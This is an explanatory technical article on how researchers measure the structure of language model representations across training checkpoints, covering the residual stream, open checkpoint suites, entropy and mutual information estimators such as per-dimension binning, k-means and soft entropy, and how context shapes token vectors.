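# Measuring how structured language model representations develop during training

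## What is a representation, and why measure it during training?

In a language model, a representation is the vector (a list of numbers) that the model computes for one piece of text at one stage of processing. These vectors initially come from random weights, but by the end of training they contain enough information about the preceding text for the model to predict the next word well. To study how the vectors change, researchers take copies of the model from different points in training, run the same text through each copy and compare the results. Nearly all of this work concerns the transformer, the standard architecture for large language models.

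### From a sentence to a prediction

To process the sentence "The boat drifted to the bank", a transformer first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If each word here is one token, the model looks up a starting vector, called an embedding, for each of the six tokens. It then passes the six vectors through a stack of layers, each of which produces one new vector per token. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025, *2 OLMo 2 Furious*). Including the embeddings, it produces 198 vectors for this sentence, or about 800,000 numbers.

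Each layer does two things. Attention brings in material from other tokens. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe it as a weighted sum: the model scores the current token and each earlier one for relevance, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and sums transformed copies of those tokens' vectors in these proportions. A feed-forward network, which is a small neural network, then works on each token's vector separately. The model adds both results to the vector it already had. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at layer $\ell$ as

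$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h$ is the vector at one token's position and the two $\Delta$ terms are the contributions of attention and the feed-forward network. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Since layers only ever add to it, whatever is in the stream stays there until a later layer adds something that cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some parts of a transformer do just that, so information about the input can disappear with depth as well as build up.

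After the last layer, $L$, comes the readout. The model normalises the final vector (written LN below) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. That yields a score for each candidate, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\leq t}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\, \text{LN}(h_L))$$

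The model predicts the next token at every position, so it uses the vector for the second "the" to assign a probability to "bank". If that probability is 1/8, the next-token loss is $-\log_2(1/8) = 3$ bits, and if it is 1/2, the loss is 1 bit. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss, averaged over billions or trillions of tokens.

### One word, many vectors

The embedding of "bank" is the same in every sentence, but what attention adds to it depends on the context. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, someone walks along a pond and notices a tree along the bank, and "pond" determines which meaning of "bank" applies. In the boat sentence and "The cheque went to the bank", the two vectors for "bank" are identical before the first layer, at least in models such as OLMo 2, which bring in word order only inside attention. After the first layer, one vector has a contribution from "boat" and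 the other has one from "cheque", and later layers can make the vectors differ more.

These models are causal, meaning that attention covers only the current token and earlier ones. "The bank was muddy" and "The bank was shut" are identical up to and including "bank", so at every layer the vector for "bank" is the same in both. An experimenter who labelled those two tokens "river" and "money" would find no difference between their vectors, however good the model.

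### What a falling loss leaves open

The usual record of a training run is the loss curve. Because the loss is an average over many predictions, a drop of a tenth of a bit might come from better grammar, better recall of names, or both. The loss also depends on the vectors only through the final probabilities. If an earlier sentence said the boat was red, and the final vector for "drifted" still held that fact in a direction the readout ignores, removing the fact from that vector would not change the loss.

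The arrangement of the vectors is even less constrained. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, and the weight matrices that act on it to match, gives a model with exactly the same behaviour. In their simplified setting, which leaves out normalisation, the residual stream can also be stretched if the weights are adjusted to match. Even the distances between vectors can then change without affecting the predictions, so two models with identical loss curves can have quite different geometry.

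Conklin and Smith (2024), in *Representations as Language*, found something like this gap in small transformers trained to turn sentences into formal expressions of their meaning. They compared loss with the organisation of the vectors across 100 runs. Until about step 600, runs with lower loss tended to have vectors that lined up more closely with individual tokens. After that the correlation vanished, although the vectors went on changing for thousands of steps. This is partly because once every run is near the lowest loss it can reach, there is little difference in loss left to correlate with anything. But that also makes the loss of little use for tracking how the vectors change from then on.

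So researchers measure the vectors directly. Most of their measures address one of three questions: how much information the vectors carry, how much context changes a token's vector, and how cleanly concepts separate, with river banks in one region and financial banks in another, for example. A model can score high on one measure and low on another. If it sent every "bank" to a single point far from all other words, its tokens would separate perfectly, but context would change nothing and the two senses of the word would be lost. If it gave each occurrence an unrelated vector, the vectors would carry plenty of information, but there would be no region for "bank" at all.

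### Checkpoints and the open model suites

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights from one point in training. Many developers who publish their weights release only the final set, so research on how models develop during training relies largely on a few model families whose developers also released earlier checkpoints.

EleutherAI built Pythia for this purpose. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained eight sizes of model on the same text in the same order, so differences between sizes cannot come from the data. They also trained a second set of eight on a version of the text without near-duplicates. They saved each model at initialisation, at ten steps that double from 1 to 512, and then at every thousandth step. OLMo 2 came later and was trained on far more text, about 4 trillion tokens for the smallest model (Allen Institute for AI, *OLMo 2 0425 1B*).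 The largest version of Hugging Face's SmolLM2 was trained on about 11 trillion tokens (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025, *SmolLM2*). The figures for the smaller versions come from Hugging Face's *SmolLM2 135M Instruct* and *SmolLM2 360M Instruct*, and the checkpoint spacing from its *SmolLM2-135M Intermediate Checkpoints*.

| Suite | Parameters | Training tokens | Public checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
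| Pythia | eight sizes, 70 million to 12 billion | about 300 billion for every size | 154 per model, mostly 2.1 billion tokens apart |
| OLMo 2 | 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion | about 4, 4.05, 5.6 and 6.6 trillion | thousands |
| SmolLM2 | 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion | 2, 4 and 11 trillion | for the 135-million model, about 250 billion tokens apart |

The difference in length matters when comparing two models' trajectories. At 300 billion tokens, a Pythia model has finished training, while OLMo 2 1B has completed less than 8% of its run. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) handles this by comparing models at similar token counts, with about 20 checkpoints each from at most the first trillion tokens. This matches the amount of text the models have seen, but not their learning rates. The learning rate controls how large each adjustment to the weights is, and it shrinks over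 the planned length of a run. On the schedule that Walsh and colleagues give for OLMo 2 7B, it is still within 1% of its peak at 300 billion tokens.

Counting in steps is worse because the amount of text per step varies between models. One step covers about 2.1 million tokens for Pythia and OLMo 2 1B, 4.2 million for OLMo 2 7B, and 8.4 million for the two larger models. By step 1,000, one model can have trained on four times as much text as another.

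The spacing of saved checkpoints limits which changes a study can detect. *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023), a study by the AI company Conjecture of Pythia models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, reports that the embeddings of digits and letters formed a clear pattern very early and then stayed stable. In one of these models, the extreme values in the residual stream took until about step 40,000 to settle. The study used checkpoints from every 1,000 steps, so it can't show what happened within the first 1,000. The gap is far larger for SmolLM2 135M, whose first checkpoint after the start of training comes at about 250 billion tokens.

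The Allen Institute for AI retrained the early part of OLMo 2 1B, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps up to step 37,000. According to its *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, the rerun is not identical to the original because training on this hardware is not fully deterministic, but both runs have checkpoints at steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 for comparison. Where early checkpoints exist, researchers often sample them on a logarithmic scale because so much changes at the start. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) uses ten logarithmically spaced checkpoints from OLMo 2 7B, from 1 billion to about 4 trillion tokens. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) follows OLMo 2 7B and the newer OLMo 3 at steps that double through most of the main stage of training.

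A sudden change in a measure may also come from a change in the training data. Ben Allal and colleagues changed SmolLM2's mix of web text, code and mathematics over four phases, partly in response to its test scores during training. OLMo 2 has a short second stage with better text and more mathematics, during which the learning rate falls to zero. Walsh and colleagues averaged the weights from three runs of that stage for the 7-billion-parameter model, and from four runs for each of the two larger models. The final models at those sizes therefore don't belong to any single training run, so a jump between one of them and the last checkpoint before it has to be interpreted with care.

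### Entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information

Entropy is a measure of how uncertain an outcome is. If an outcome $A$ takes each value $a$ with probability $p(a)$, its entropy in bits is

$$H(A) = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits. A fair die has an entropy of $\log_2 6$, or 2.58 bits. A die loaded to show a six half the time and each other face a tenth of the time has 2.16 bits. Dividing the entropy by its largest possible value gives the normalised entropy, which is 1 for the fair die, 0.84 for the loaded one and 0 for a die that always shows a six. For representations, the outcome is the region of space a vector falls in. A normalised entropy near 1 means the vectors are spread evenly over the regions, and 0 means they are all in one region.

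Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once one knows something else:

$$H(A \mid B) = \sum_b p(b)\, H(A \mid B = b)$$

If we roll a fair die and learn only whether the result is odd or even, three equally likely faces remain, so the conditional entropy is $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. For a language model, the known variable $B$ might be the token. If the vectors for the token "bank" still scatter over many regions, the surrounding sentences account for the scatter. Conklin and Smith average this remaining entropy over all tokens and call the result variation.

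Mutual information is the difference between the two quantities, or how much knowing $B$ reduces the uncertainty about $A$:

$$I(A;B) = H(A) - H(A \mid B)$$

The mutual information between a die's face and its odd-or-even label is 2.58 − 1.58 = 1 bit. It is symmetric, so the label provides 1 bit about the face and the face provides 1 bit about the label. A coin tossed next to the die shares 0 bits with it. *Learning Is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) applies mutual information to the representations $Z$ of large models. The paper uses "complexity" for $I(X;Z)$, the information that $Z$ shares with the input $X$, and "expressivity" for $I(Y;Z)$, the information that $Z$ shares with the text $Y$ that the model has to predict.

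Mutual information doesn't depend on how the values are arranged. If the six faces of the die are painted six different colours, in any order, the colour still shares exactly 1 bit with whether the roll is odd or even. Similarly, vectors that encode a word's sense in two tidy clusters can have the same mutual information with that sense as vectors that encode it in a scrambled but consistent pattern. To measure how easily the sense can be extracted, researchers use a probe, which is a small classifier or regressor trained to predict a property, such as the river or money sense of a word, from a model's vectors while the model's own weights stay fixed. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the property is decodable from the vectors, whether or not the model uses it.

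The entropy formulas apply to a finite set of outcomes, such as the six faces of a die. To use them on vectors of 4,096 real numbers, we first have to divide the space into a finite number of regions, and the entropy we get depends on how we divide it.

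## How is the entropy of a set of vectors estimated?

One version of entropy needs no regions at all. Differential entropy replaces the sum over outcomes with an integral over the probability density $f$ of the vectors:

$$h(Z) = -\int f(z)\log_2 f(z)\,dz$$

Differential entropy, the form of entropy defined for continuous values, depends on the scale of the numbers. A number drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1 has a differential entropy of 0 bits. Doubling that number raises its entropy to 1 bit, and halving it instead lowers the entropy to −1 bit. Doubling every entry of a 4,096-number vector adds 4,096 bits, although stretching a model's vectors need not change its predictions. Conklin and colleagues avoid differential entropy for this reason, and because they would first have to fit a probability distribution to the vectors.

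### Why the exact mutual information is no help

Mutual information does not change with scale, but an exact measurement of it would not show how representations change during training. A trained network normally computes its vectors without any randomness, so the same text always gives the same vector, and two different texts almost never give exactly the same one. A vector known to unlimited precision therefore identifies its input, and the mutual information between the two is the entropy of the input. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) show in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that, for networks with strictly increasing activation functions, this mutual information is constant if the inputs come from a finite dataset and infinite if they are continuous. The same reasoning applies to a token's vector in a language model. If the vector identifies all the text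 so far, it also identifies the token, so the exact mutual information between vector and token is the same at every layer and every checkpoint.

*Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) studied small networks with 4,096 equally likely inputs, so the true mutual information between the input and a layer was always 12 bits. The paper estimated it by dividing each neuron's output range into 30 equal intervals and treating the pattern of intervals across a whole layer as the outcome. This estimate fell over much of training.

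To explain the fall, Goldfeld and colleagues added a little random noise to every neuron's output, which makes the mutual information finite and lets it change, and estimated it with a method whose error they could bound. In one layer of three neurons, the estimate rose early in training as the vectors for different inputs spread out. It dropped from about epoch 80 (the 80th pass through the data), when the vectors began to cluster. When the researchers added a penalty that kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal, the vectors did not cluster and the estimate did not drop. The binned entropy had different values from the noisy mutual information, but it rose and fell at similar times. They concluded that the earlier binned curves had tracked clustering.

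The estimate depends heavily on the bin size. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) illustrates this with 512 data points in four classes. If the classes form clusters of equal size and each cluster falls into its own bin, the estimate is 2 bits. If one bin covers everything, the estimate is 0, and if every point has its own bin, it is $\log_2 512 = 9$ bits. The true value is 9 bits in all three cases. Geiger adds that methods that smooth the data with noise or a kernel depend in the same way on the width of the smoothing. Estimates from different methods are therefore not directly comparable.

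Conklin and Smith accept that binned entropy reflects clustering more than the true entropy, but reply that they want to measure clustering. That seems fair as long as their conclusions are also about geometry. A fall in binned entropy means the vectors have bunched together relative to the bins. It doesn't follow that the model has lost information about its input, because later layers may still respond differently to two vectors in the same bin.

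### Binning each dimension

Conklin and Smith's own estimator works on one dimension at a time. They find the smallest and largest value in that dimension, cut the range into $N$ bins of equal width, and count the share of vectors in each bin. They then compute the entropy of these shares and average over the set of dimensions $D$:

$$H_{dw}(V) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\sum_{n=1}^{N} -p(V_{dn})\log p(V_{dn})$$

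Here $p(V_{dn})$ is the share of vectors whose value in dimension $d$ falls into bin $n$. Dividing by $\log N$ gives the normalised entropy.

Small samples bias such estimates downwards. Suppose we toss a fair coin twice and calculate its entropy from the two results. Half the time we get one head and one tail and calculate 1 bit, which is correct, but otherwise both tosses match and we calculate 0. The average is 0.5 bits, half the true value. Conklin and Smith apply the Miller–Madow correction, which adds $(K-1)/2M$ nats, where $K$ is the number of non-empty bins and $M$ is the number of samples. (Nats are the unit of entropy for natural logarithms, and one nat is 1.44 bits.) For the two tosses, the correction raises the average to 0.68 bits, which is still too low.

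The bias is worse for conditional entropy because there are fewer samples for each label. A corpus may contain a million tokens but only three occurrences of "estuary", so the estimated entropy of the "estuary" vectors is too low. Subtracting a conditional entropy that is too low makes the estimated mutual information too high. If a token occurs only once, its binned entropy is 0, and the correction adds nothing because only one bin is occupied.

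Binning the whole vector, as the 2017 study did, can miss changes that appear when each neuron is binned separately. Goldfeld and colleagues tried both methods on a network that classifies 10,000 images of handwritten digits. With whole vectors, nearly every image landed in its own cell even with two bins per neuron, and the entropy was close to its maximum of 13.3 bits at every layer and epoch. When they binned neurons separately, the entropy of most neurons in the third layer fell gradually.

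Estimating entropy one dimension at a time misses any pattern across dimensions. Suppose the vectors for one word are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and those for another are (0, 1) and (1, 0). In each dimension, both words have one 0 and one 1, so the estimated mutual information between vector and word is zero, even though the full vector always identifies the word. Conklin and Smith acknowledge this limit and note that one could bin pairs or larger sets of dimensions. With ten bins per dimension, however, binning six dimensions together produces a million cells.

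Stretching or shifting a dimension doesn't change the entropy estimate, but rotating the vectors can, although Conklin and Smith describe the estimator as invariant to linear transformations. For example, with three bins per dimension, four vectors at the corners of a square, (±1, ±1), have a normalised entropy of 0.63, because half of each dimension's values fall in the lowest bin and half in the highest. Rotating the square by 45 degrees moves half the values to the middle bin and leaves a quarter at each end, which raises the normalised entropy to 0.95. The rotation doesn't change the distances between the vectors, and Elhage and colleagues pointed out that rotating the residual stream need not change the model's behaviour either.

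The estimate also depends on where the bins are placed. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) applied two binning methods to the same network and found less compression with fixed bins than with bins that adapt to the distribution of the activity. Conklin and Smith's bins adapt only to the range of the values. If 999 values lie between −1 and 1 and one value is 100, all 999 fall into the first of ten equal-width bins.

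### Clustering with k-means

*The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) estimates how much each layer's vectors reveal about the input token. The vectors have 512 dimensions, too many for whole-vector binning, so the paper uses k-means clusters in place of bins. K-means starts with a set of centres, assigns every vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps.

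In one study, researchers collected 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent subwords, sorted their vectors at each layer into 10,000 clusters, and calculated the mutual information between clusters and tokens from their counts. In a left-to-right language model, information about the current token fell from the lower to the upper layers, while information about the next token rose.

Because clusters depend on the whole vector, k-means could separate the two words above perfectly with four clusters. But the results depend on the settings, and later papers have used quite different ones. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) used 1,000 clusters and at most a million vectors. *How does Architecture Influence the Base Capabilities of Pre-trained Language Models?* (2024) used 2,000 clusters and 6.94 million tokens. The largest possible entropy is 10 bits with 1,000 clusters, 11 with 2,000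 and 13.3 with 10,000, so the raw entropies are not comparable. The clustering is also partly random. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018), which Voita and colleagues followed in using clusters, ran it several times and averaged the results.

Sample size is a problem here too. 10,000 clusters and 1,000 subwords give 10 million possible combinations, twice the number of occurrences counted. Voita and colleagues warn that mutual information is difficult to estimate directly from a finite sample. They checked their findings with canonical correlation analysis, which looks for linear relations between two sets of vectors.

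Another drawback of k-means for studying training is that it places its centres wherever the vectors are. If all the vectors moved into one small region between two checkpoints, k-means would divide that region as finely as it had divided the larger one. It is therefore better suited to measuring information about labels than to measuring how widely the vectors spread overall.

### Soft entropy

Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, a doctoral thesis, introduced an estimator that needs neither bins nor clusters. It works as follows:

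1. Divide each vector $z$ by its length, so that it lies on a sphere of radius 1. Call the result $\bar z$.
2. Draw $m$ reference points $w_1, \dots, w_m$ at random from the surface of the sphere.
3. Take the cosine between $\bar z$ and every reference point. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
4. Divide the cosines by a temperature $\varepsilon$ and apply a softmax, which gives one weight for each reference point.
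5. Average the weights over all vectors, and compute the entropy of the averages.

In symbols, for $M$ vectors:

$$q_i(z) = \frac{\exp(\bar z \cdot w_i/\varepsilon)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\exp(\bar z \cdot w_j/\varepsilon)}, \qquad \hat p_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_z q_i(z), \qquad H_{\text{soft}} = -\frac{1}{\log m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \hat p_i \log \hat p_i$$

A small example in two dimensions can be worked by hand. We use a temperature of 0.5 and four points, which we place at east (1, 0), north (0, 1), west (−1, 0) and south (0, −1) instead of drawing them at random. The vector (3, 0) has length 3, so scaling it to length 1 gives (1, 0). Its cosines with the four points are 1, 0, −1 and 0. Dividing by 0.5 gives 2, 0, −2 and 0, and the softmax turns these into weights of 0.776, 0.105, 0.014 and 0.105. A second vector, (0, 10), is scaled to (0, 1) and has weights of 0.105, 0.776, 0.105 and 0.014. Averaging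 the two vectors' weights for each point gives 0.44, 0.44, 0.06 and 0.06. The entropy of these averages is 1.53 bits out of a possible 2, so the normalised soft entropy is 0.76.

If the second vector pointed west instead, the score would be 0.87. Counting nearest points would give 1 bit in both cases, because each vector would be nearest to a different point. Soft entropy is higher for opposite directions than for perpendicular ones because it depends on how far apart the occupied regions are. With both vectors pointing east, the score is still 0.53, because even one vector spreads some weight over all four points.

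A lower temperature reduces this spread. As the temperature approaches zero, each vector's weight concentrates on the nearest reference point, and soft entropy becomes the entropy computed by ordinary binning with $m$ regions. *K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments* (2026) derives the equivalent limit for k-means, in which soft clusters become hard.

To get the entropy for a single label, such as the token "bank", Conklin and colleagues average the weights of only the vectors with that label. For a whole model, they compute the entropy at each layer and average over layers.

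### Setting the temperature

A softmax temperature that works for a narrow model fails for a wide one, because random directions in high-dimensional spaces are nearly always close to perpendicular. *Angular Regularization for Positive-Unlabeled Learning on the Hypersphere* (2025) proves that the cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions has mean 0 and variance $1/d$, so a typical cosine is about ±0.125 in 64 dimensions but only ±0.016 in 4,096. At a fixed temperature, the softmax turns these smaller cosines into nearly equal weights, and the vectors of a wide model look evenly spread however they are arranged.

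Conklin and colleagues solve this by working out what the temperature should be if every vector pointed in the same direction. The entropy ought then to be as low as possible, or $\log m$ below its maximum. If we treat the cosines as normally distributed with variance $1/d$, the entropy falls short of the maximum by roughly $1/(2d\varepsilon^2)$. Setting the two equal gives

$$\frac{1}{2d\varepsilon^2} = \log m \quad\Rightarrow\quad \varepsilon \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2d\log m}}$$

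with natural logarithms. In their experiments, they use tighter bounds that lead to the same formula when $d$ is large. With 100 reference points, the temperature is about 0.041 for 64 dimensions and 0.0051 for 4,096. If one used 0.041 for both, the 4,096-dimensional vectors would have a normalised entropy of around 0.98 even if they were all identical.

The thesis did not use this calibration. Conklin used 50 points and multiplied the cosines by 100, which is equivalent to a temperature of 0.01. The later formula gives 0.01 only for vectors with about 1,280 dimensions, so soft entropies from the thesis and the 2026 paper are on different scales.

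### What changes each estimate, and what it costs

The three estimators respond to different changes in the vectors, which follows from how each one defines its regions:

| Change to the vectors | Binning by dimension | K-means | Soft entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the length of all of them | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Change the length of only some | changes | changes | no effect |
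| Stretch one dimension | no effect | changes | changes |
| Rotate the whole space | changes | no effect | no effect on average |
| Add the same vector to all of them | no effect | no effect | changes |

Soft entropy ignores the length of vectors. Conklin and colleagues argue that cosines are standard in language research and that a vector's length may mostly reflect the word's frequency. Ignoring length is also easier to justify in the last layer, because the model normalises the final vector before the readout. Length matters more in earlier layers, where an update of a given size changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one.

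The last row of the table shows a less obvious problem. If training adds a large common component to every vector, they all end up pointing in roughly the same direction and soft entropy falls, even though the distances between them don't change. The number of reference points also limits the estimate. With 100 points in 4,096 dimensions, the estimate depends only on each normalised vector's cosines with those points, so a difference between two vectors has no effect if it is at right angles to all 100 points.

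The advantage of soft entropy is speed. For OLMo 2 32B, which has 64 layers and 5,120-number vectors, a single 512-token text produces about 168 million numbers. Conklin and colleagues calculate that sorting them into 50 bins would take 50 times the memory. Keeping running counts would save most of that memory, but binning would still need a first pass through the data to find the range of each dimension. K-means would need a separate clustering for each layer at each of about 150 checkpoints, and then another pass to assign the vectors to clusters. Soft entropy needs one pass, with reference points drawn in advance. Processing 10,000 texts took between 10 minutes on two H100 GPUs and 70 minutes on eight, depending on the model.

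This estimation method does not remove the small-sample bias. The average of a few sets of weights is usually less even than the average of many, so rare labels still get entropies that are too low. Conklin and colleagues found that estimates for single tokens and for sequences of two or three began to settle by 5,000 texts, but sequences of four were too rare for reliable results. They compare models run on the same text and don't claim to recover the true entropy. The comparison should cancel much of the bias, but may not cancel all of it, because the size of the bias depends on how spread out the vectors are.

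### How well tested is soft entropy?

The main test against known entropies comes from Conklin's thesis. Conklin drew samples from random normal distributions with 16 to 256 dimensions, whose differential entropy has an exact formula, and averaged the errors over 1,000 distributions per setting. Binning tended to underestimate the entropy, especially in higher dimensions, and k-means tended to overestimate it. Soft entropy's estimates fell in between. With only 100 samples, soft entropy had the smallest error of the three, though k-means was slightly more accurate in the higher dimensions.

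These results are encouraging, but they test soft entropy only indirectly. To compare it with differential entropy, Conklin had to convert one into the other using the widths of the regions, and notes that this conversion may introduce errors. The conversion also has to supply all the information about scale, because doubling every sample changes the differential entropy but not the soft entropy. The accuracy therefore depends on both soft entropy and the conversion. Conklin also cautions that the vectors inside real models probably resemble mixtures of several distributions more than a single normal one. The test stopped at 256 dimensions, a sixteenth of the width of OLMo 2 7B.

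Conklin and colleagues ran two robustness checks on OLMo 2 7B's checkpoints. With 50 reference points instead of 100, the mutual information was slightly higher but still rose at first and fell later. They also compared three kinds of text: C4 (a broad sample of web pages), Tulu (prompts and responses), and MMLU (exam questions). The mutual information rose and then fell for all three, and was higher for Tulu and MMLU than for C4.

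Neither check varies the temperature, which acts like the bin size and could affect the result. In a single-neuron example, Goldfeld and colleagues found that mutual information rose and then fell when the added noise was small, but only rose when more noise smoothed the estimate further. Repeating the OLMo 2 analysis at half and double the calibrated temperature would show whether the amount of smoothing can also change the trend there.

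There is little independent evidence on how accurate soft entropy is. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) uses it to analyse networks that solve optimisation problems, but does not test its accuracy. *Anchor Divergence for Semantic Geometry in Contrastive Learning* (2026) proves that a related measure, which also applies a softmax to random points on a sphere, converges to a fixed value as the number of points grows. This makes it plausible that which random points are drawn has little effect on soft entropy when there are enough of them, but it doesn't establish that 100 are enough.

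*When Can You Trust Neural Critics?* (Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi, 2026) applied a stricter test to a different family of estimators, which train a small neural network to estimate mutual information. The test used artificial data with a known amount of mutual information, in 4,096 and 5,120 dimensions, and measured how much of it each method recovered. All three methods gave stable results across repeated runs and ranked stronger signals above weaker ones, but they recovered far too little of the information. A control network that was given the direction containing the signal recovered 98.7% of the information in 4,096 dimensions and 93.3% in 5,120. Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind for soft entropy at the widths of large language models.

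## How much does context change a token's vector?

An entropy estimator can measure the spread of all the vectors in a layer, or only of those for one token. Comparing the two shows how far the token itself fixes its vector and how much room is left for the surrounding text. Conklin and Smith do this with variation, the average entropy that remains once the label is known, and a second measure, regularity. For a set of labels $S$, such as all the different tokens in a dataset,

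$$\text{variation} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S} H(Z\mid s), \qquad \text{regularity} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\big(H(Z)-H(Z\mid s)\big)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the entropy of all the vectors and $H(Z\mid s)$ is the entropy of the vectors with label $s$.

If variation is 0, all the vectors for a token are in the same place in every sentence. If it equals $H(Z)$, two occurrences of "bank" are on average no more alike than two tokens picked at random. Variation and regularity add up to $H(Z)$, so if $H(Z)$ stays the same, one can rise only if the other falls. But $H(Z)$ also changes during training, so both can fall at once.

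As an example, take one dimension with four bins and eight vectors, four for token A and four for token B:

| | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 bits |
| Token B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 bits |
| All vectors | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.91 bits |

Variation is the average of 0.81 and 1.00, or 0.91 bits. Regularity is 1.91 − 0.91 = 1.00 bits, as expected, since the token determines which half of the range the vector is in. Dividing by the largest possible entropy, 2 bits, gives normalised values of 0.95 for the total, 0.45 for variation and 0.50 for regularity.

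The two tokens are equally common here. When they aren't, a plain average over labels no longer gives the mutual information. Suppose A occurs 92 times, always in bin 1, and B occurs eight times, twice in each bin. The total entropy is 0.42 bits and variation is 1 bit, the average of 0 and 2, so regularity is −0.58 bits, but mutual information can't be negative. If we weight each token by how often it occurs, variation is 0.16 bits and regularity is 0.26 bits.

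Conklin and colleagues use the weighted average for large models. They also tried the plain average on the OLMo 2 checkpoints and saw the same rise and fall in mutual information. The choice still affects how to interpret a value, because the plain average counts "estuary" as much as "the", while a few very common tokens dominate the weighted average.

### Useful context or scatter?

A token's vectors can vary widely between sentences without the differences being useful. Even with random weights, attention mixes other tokens' vectors into the vector for "bank", so that vector differs between sentences before the model has learned anything.

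In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the weights inside the layers of trained models with random numbers and followed the vectors of 96 long documents from layer to layer. When the random weights were large, the vectors within a document usually ended up scattered in many directions. These vectors could easily have high variation, yet it was hard to tell which document they came from. When the random weights were small, the vectors within each document usually collapsed towards a few directions. Eight trained models all ended up between these two extremes.

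To find out whether variation reflects context in any systematic way, we can check whether occurrences with the same preceding word also have similar vectors. Suppose that in the example above, half of each token's occurrences follow "the" and half follow "a":

| | After "the" | After "a" |
|---|---|---|
| Token A | bins 1 and 1 | bins 1 and 2 |
| Token B | bins 3 and 3 | bins 4 and 4 |

Only the top-right group still has any entropy (1 bit), so the average over the four groups is 0.25 bits. The preceding word therefore accounts for 0.66 of the 0.91 bits of variation. If B had fallen once in bin 3 and once in bin 4 after each word, the preceding word would have explained none of B's variation.

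### Adding one word at a time

Conklin and colleagues use labels of one to four tokens. Ideally the label would be the whole preceding text, but most long contexts occur only once. For the last word of "drifted to the bank", the labels are "bank" (token), "the bank" (bigram), "to the bank" (trigram) and "drifted to the bank" (quadgram). The vector is always the one for "bank", so each longer label picks out a subset of the vectors with the shorter one.

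They call this back-off, after a technique in which older language models used a shorter sequence when the data lacked the longer one. They keep a separate estimate for each length, whereas some of those older models blended the lengths.

Because the bigram contains the token, its mutual information with the vector includes the token's. The chain rule separates the two:

$$I(Z; x_t, x_{t-1}) = I(Z; x_t) + I(Z; x_{t-1}\mid x_t)$$

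Here $x_t$ is the current token and $x_{t-1}$ is the one before it. In the example, the bigram has 1.66 bits of mutual information with the vector. The current token accounts for 1.00 bit, and the preceding token adds 0.66. Dividing by the total entropy, $H(Z)$, gives shares of 52% for the current token and 34% for the preceding one. The remaining 13% or so is the residual, which the labels don't explain. For real models, Conklin and colleagues extend the decomposition to the quadgram before calculating the residual.

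The order of the terms affects the result because the chain rule starts with the current token, so anything that both words reveal counts towards that token's share. "Angeles" nearly always follows "Los", so "Los" adds almost nothing as a label, even if attention to "Los" changes the vector a lot. The shares measure how well the labels predict a vector, which isn't quite the same as how far context has moved it.

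### Larger models hold more context

Conklin and colleagues tracked these shares through the pretraining of OLMo 2 at 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The current token and the three before it accounted for most of the entropy. They think this is because words in natural language depend most on their neighbours. The 1-billion-parameter model had a larger token share and a smaller context share than the two bigger models. The paper plots the shares as curves and gives no percentages, so it is more useful for ranking the models than for comparing them precisely.

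Conklin found a similar pattern in the thesis, using Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and 256,000 Wikipedia sentences. To compare models of different widths, Conklin split the vectors into 32-dimensional pieces and averaged the entropy of the pieces. Larger models had a smaller token share, larger bigram and trigram shares, and a larger residual.

Larger Pythia models are both wider and deeper, so comparing them can't separate the effects of width and depth. Conklin therefore compared versions of BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. Widening the vectors from 128 to 768 dimensions raised the context share more than going from 2 layers to 12. Adding layers raised the residual more than widening did. There is also some evidence that the context share captures something useful. Among 25 BERT models with different random starting weights,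 those with a higher context share tended to do better later at judging whether one sentence follows from another (a correlation of 0.41).

### Rare sequences and the residual

As labels get longer, the sample soon has too few vectors for each one. Ten thousand texts of up to 512 tokens provide about 5 million vectors per layer, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs and 125 trillion triples. Many quadgrams therefore occur only once or twice.

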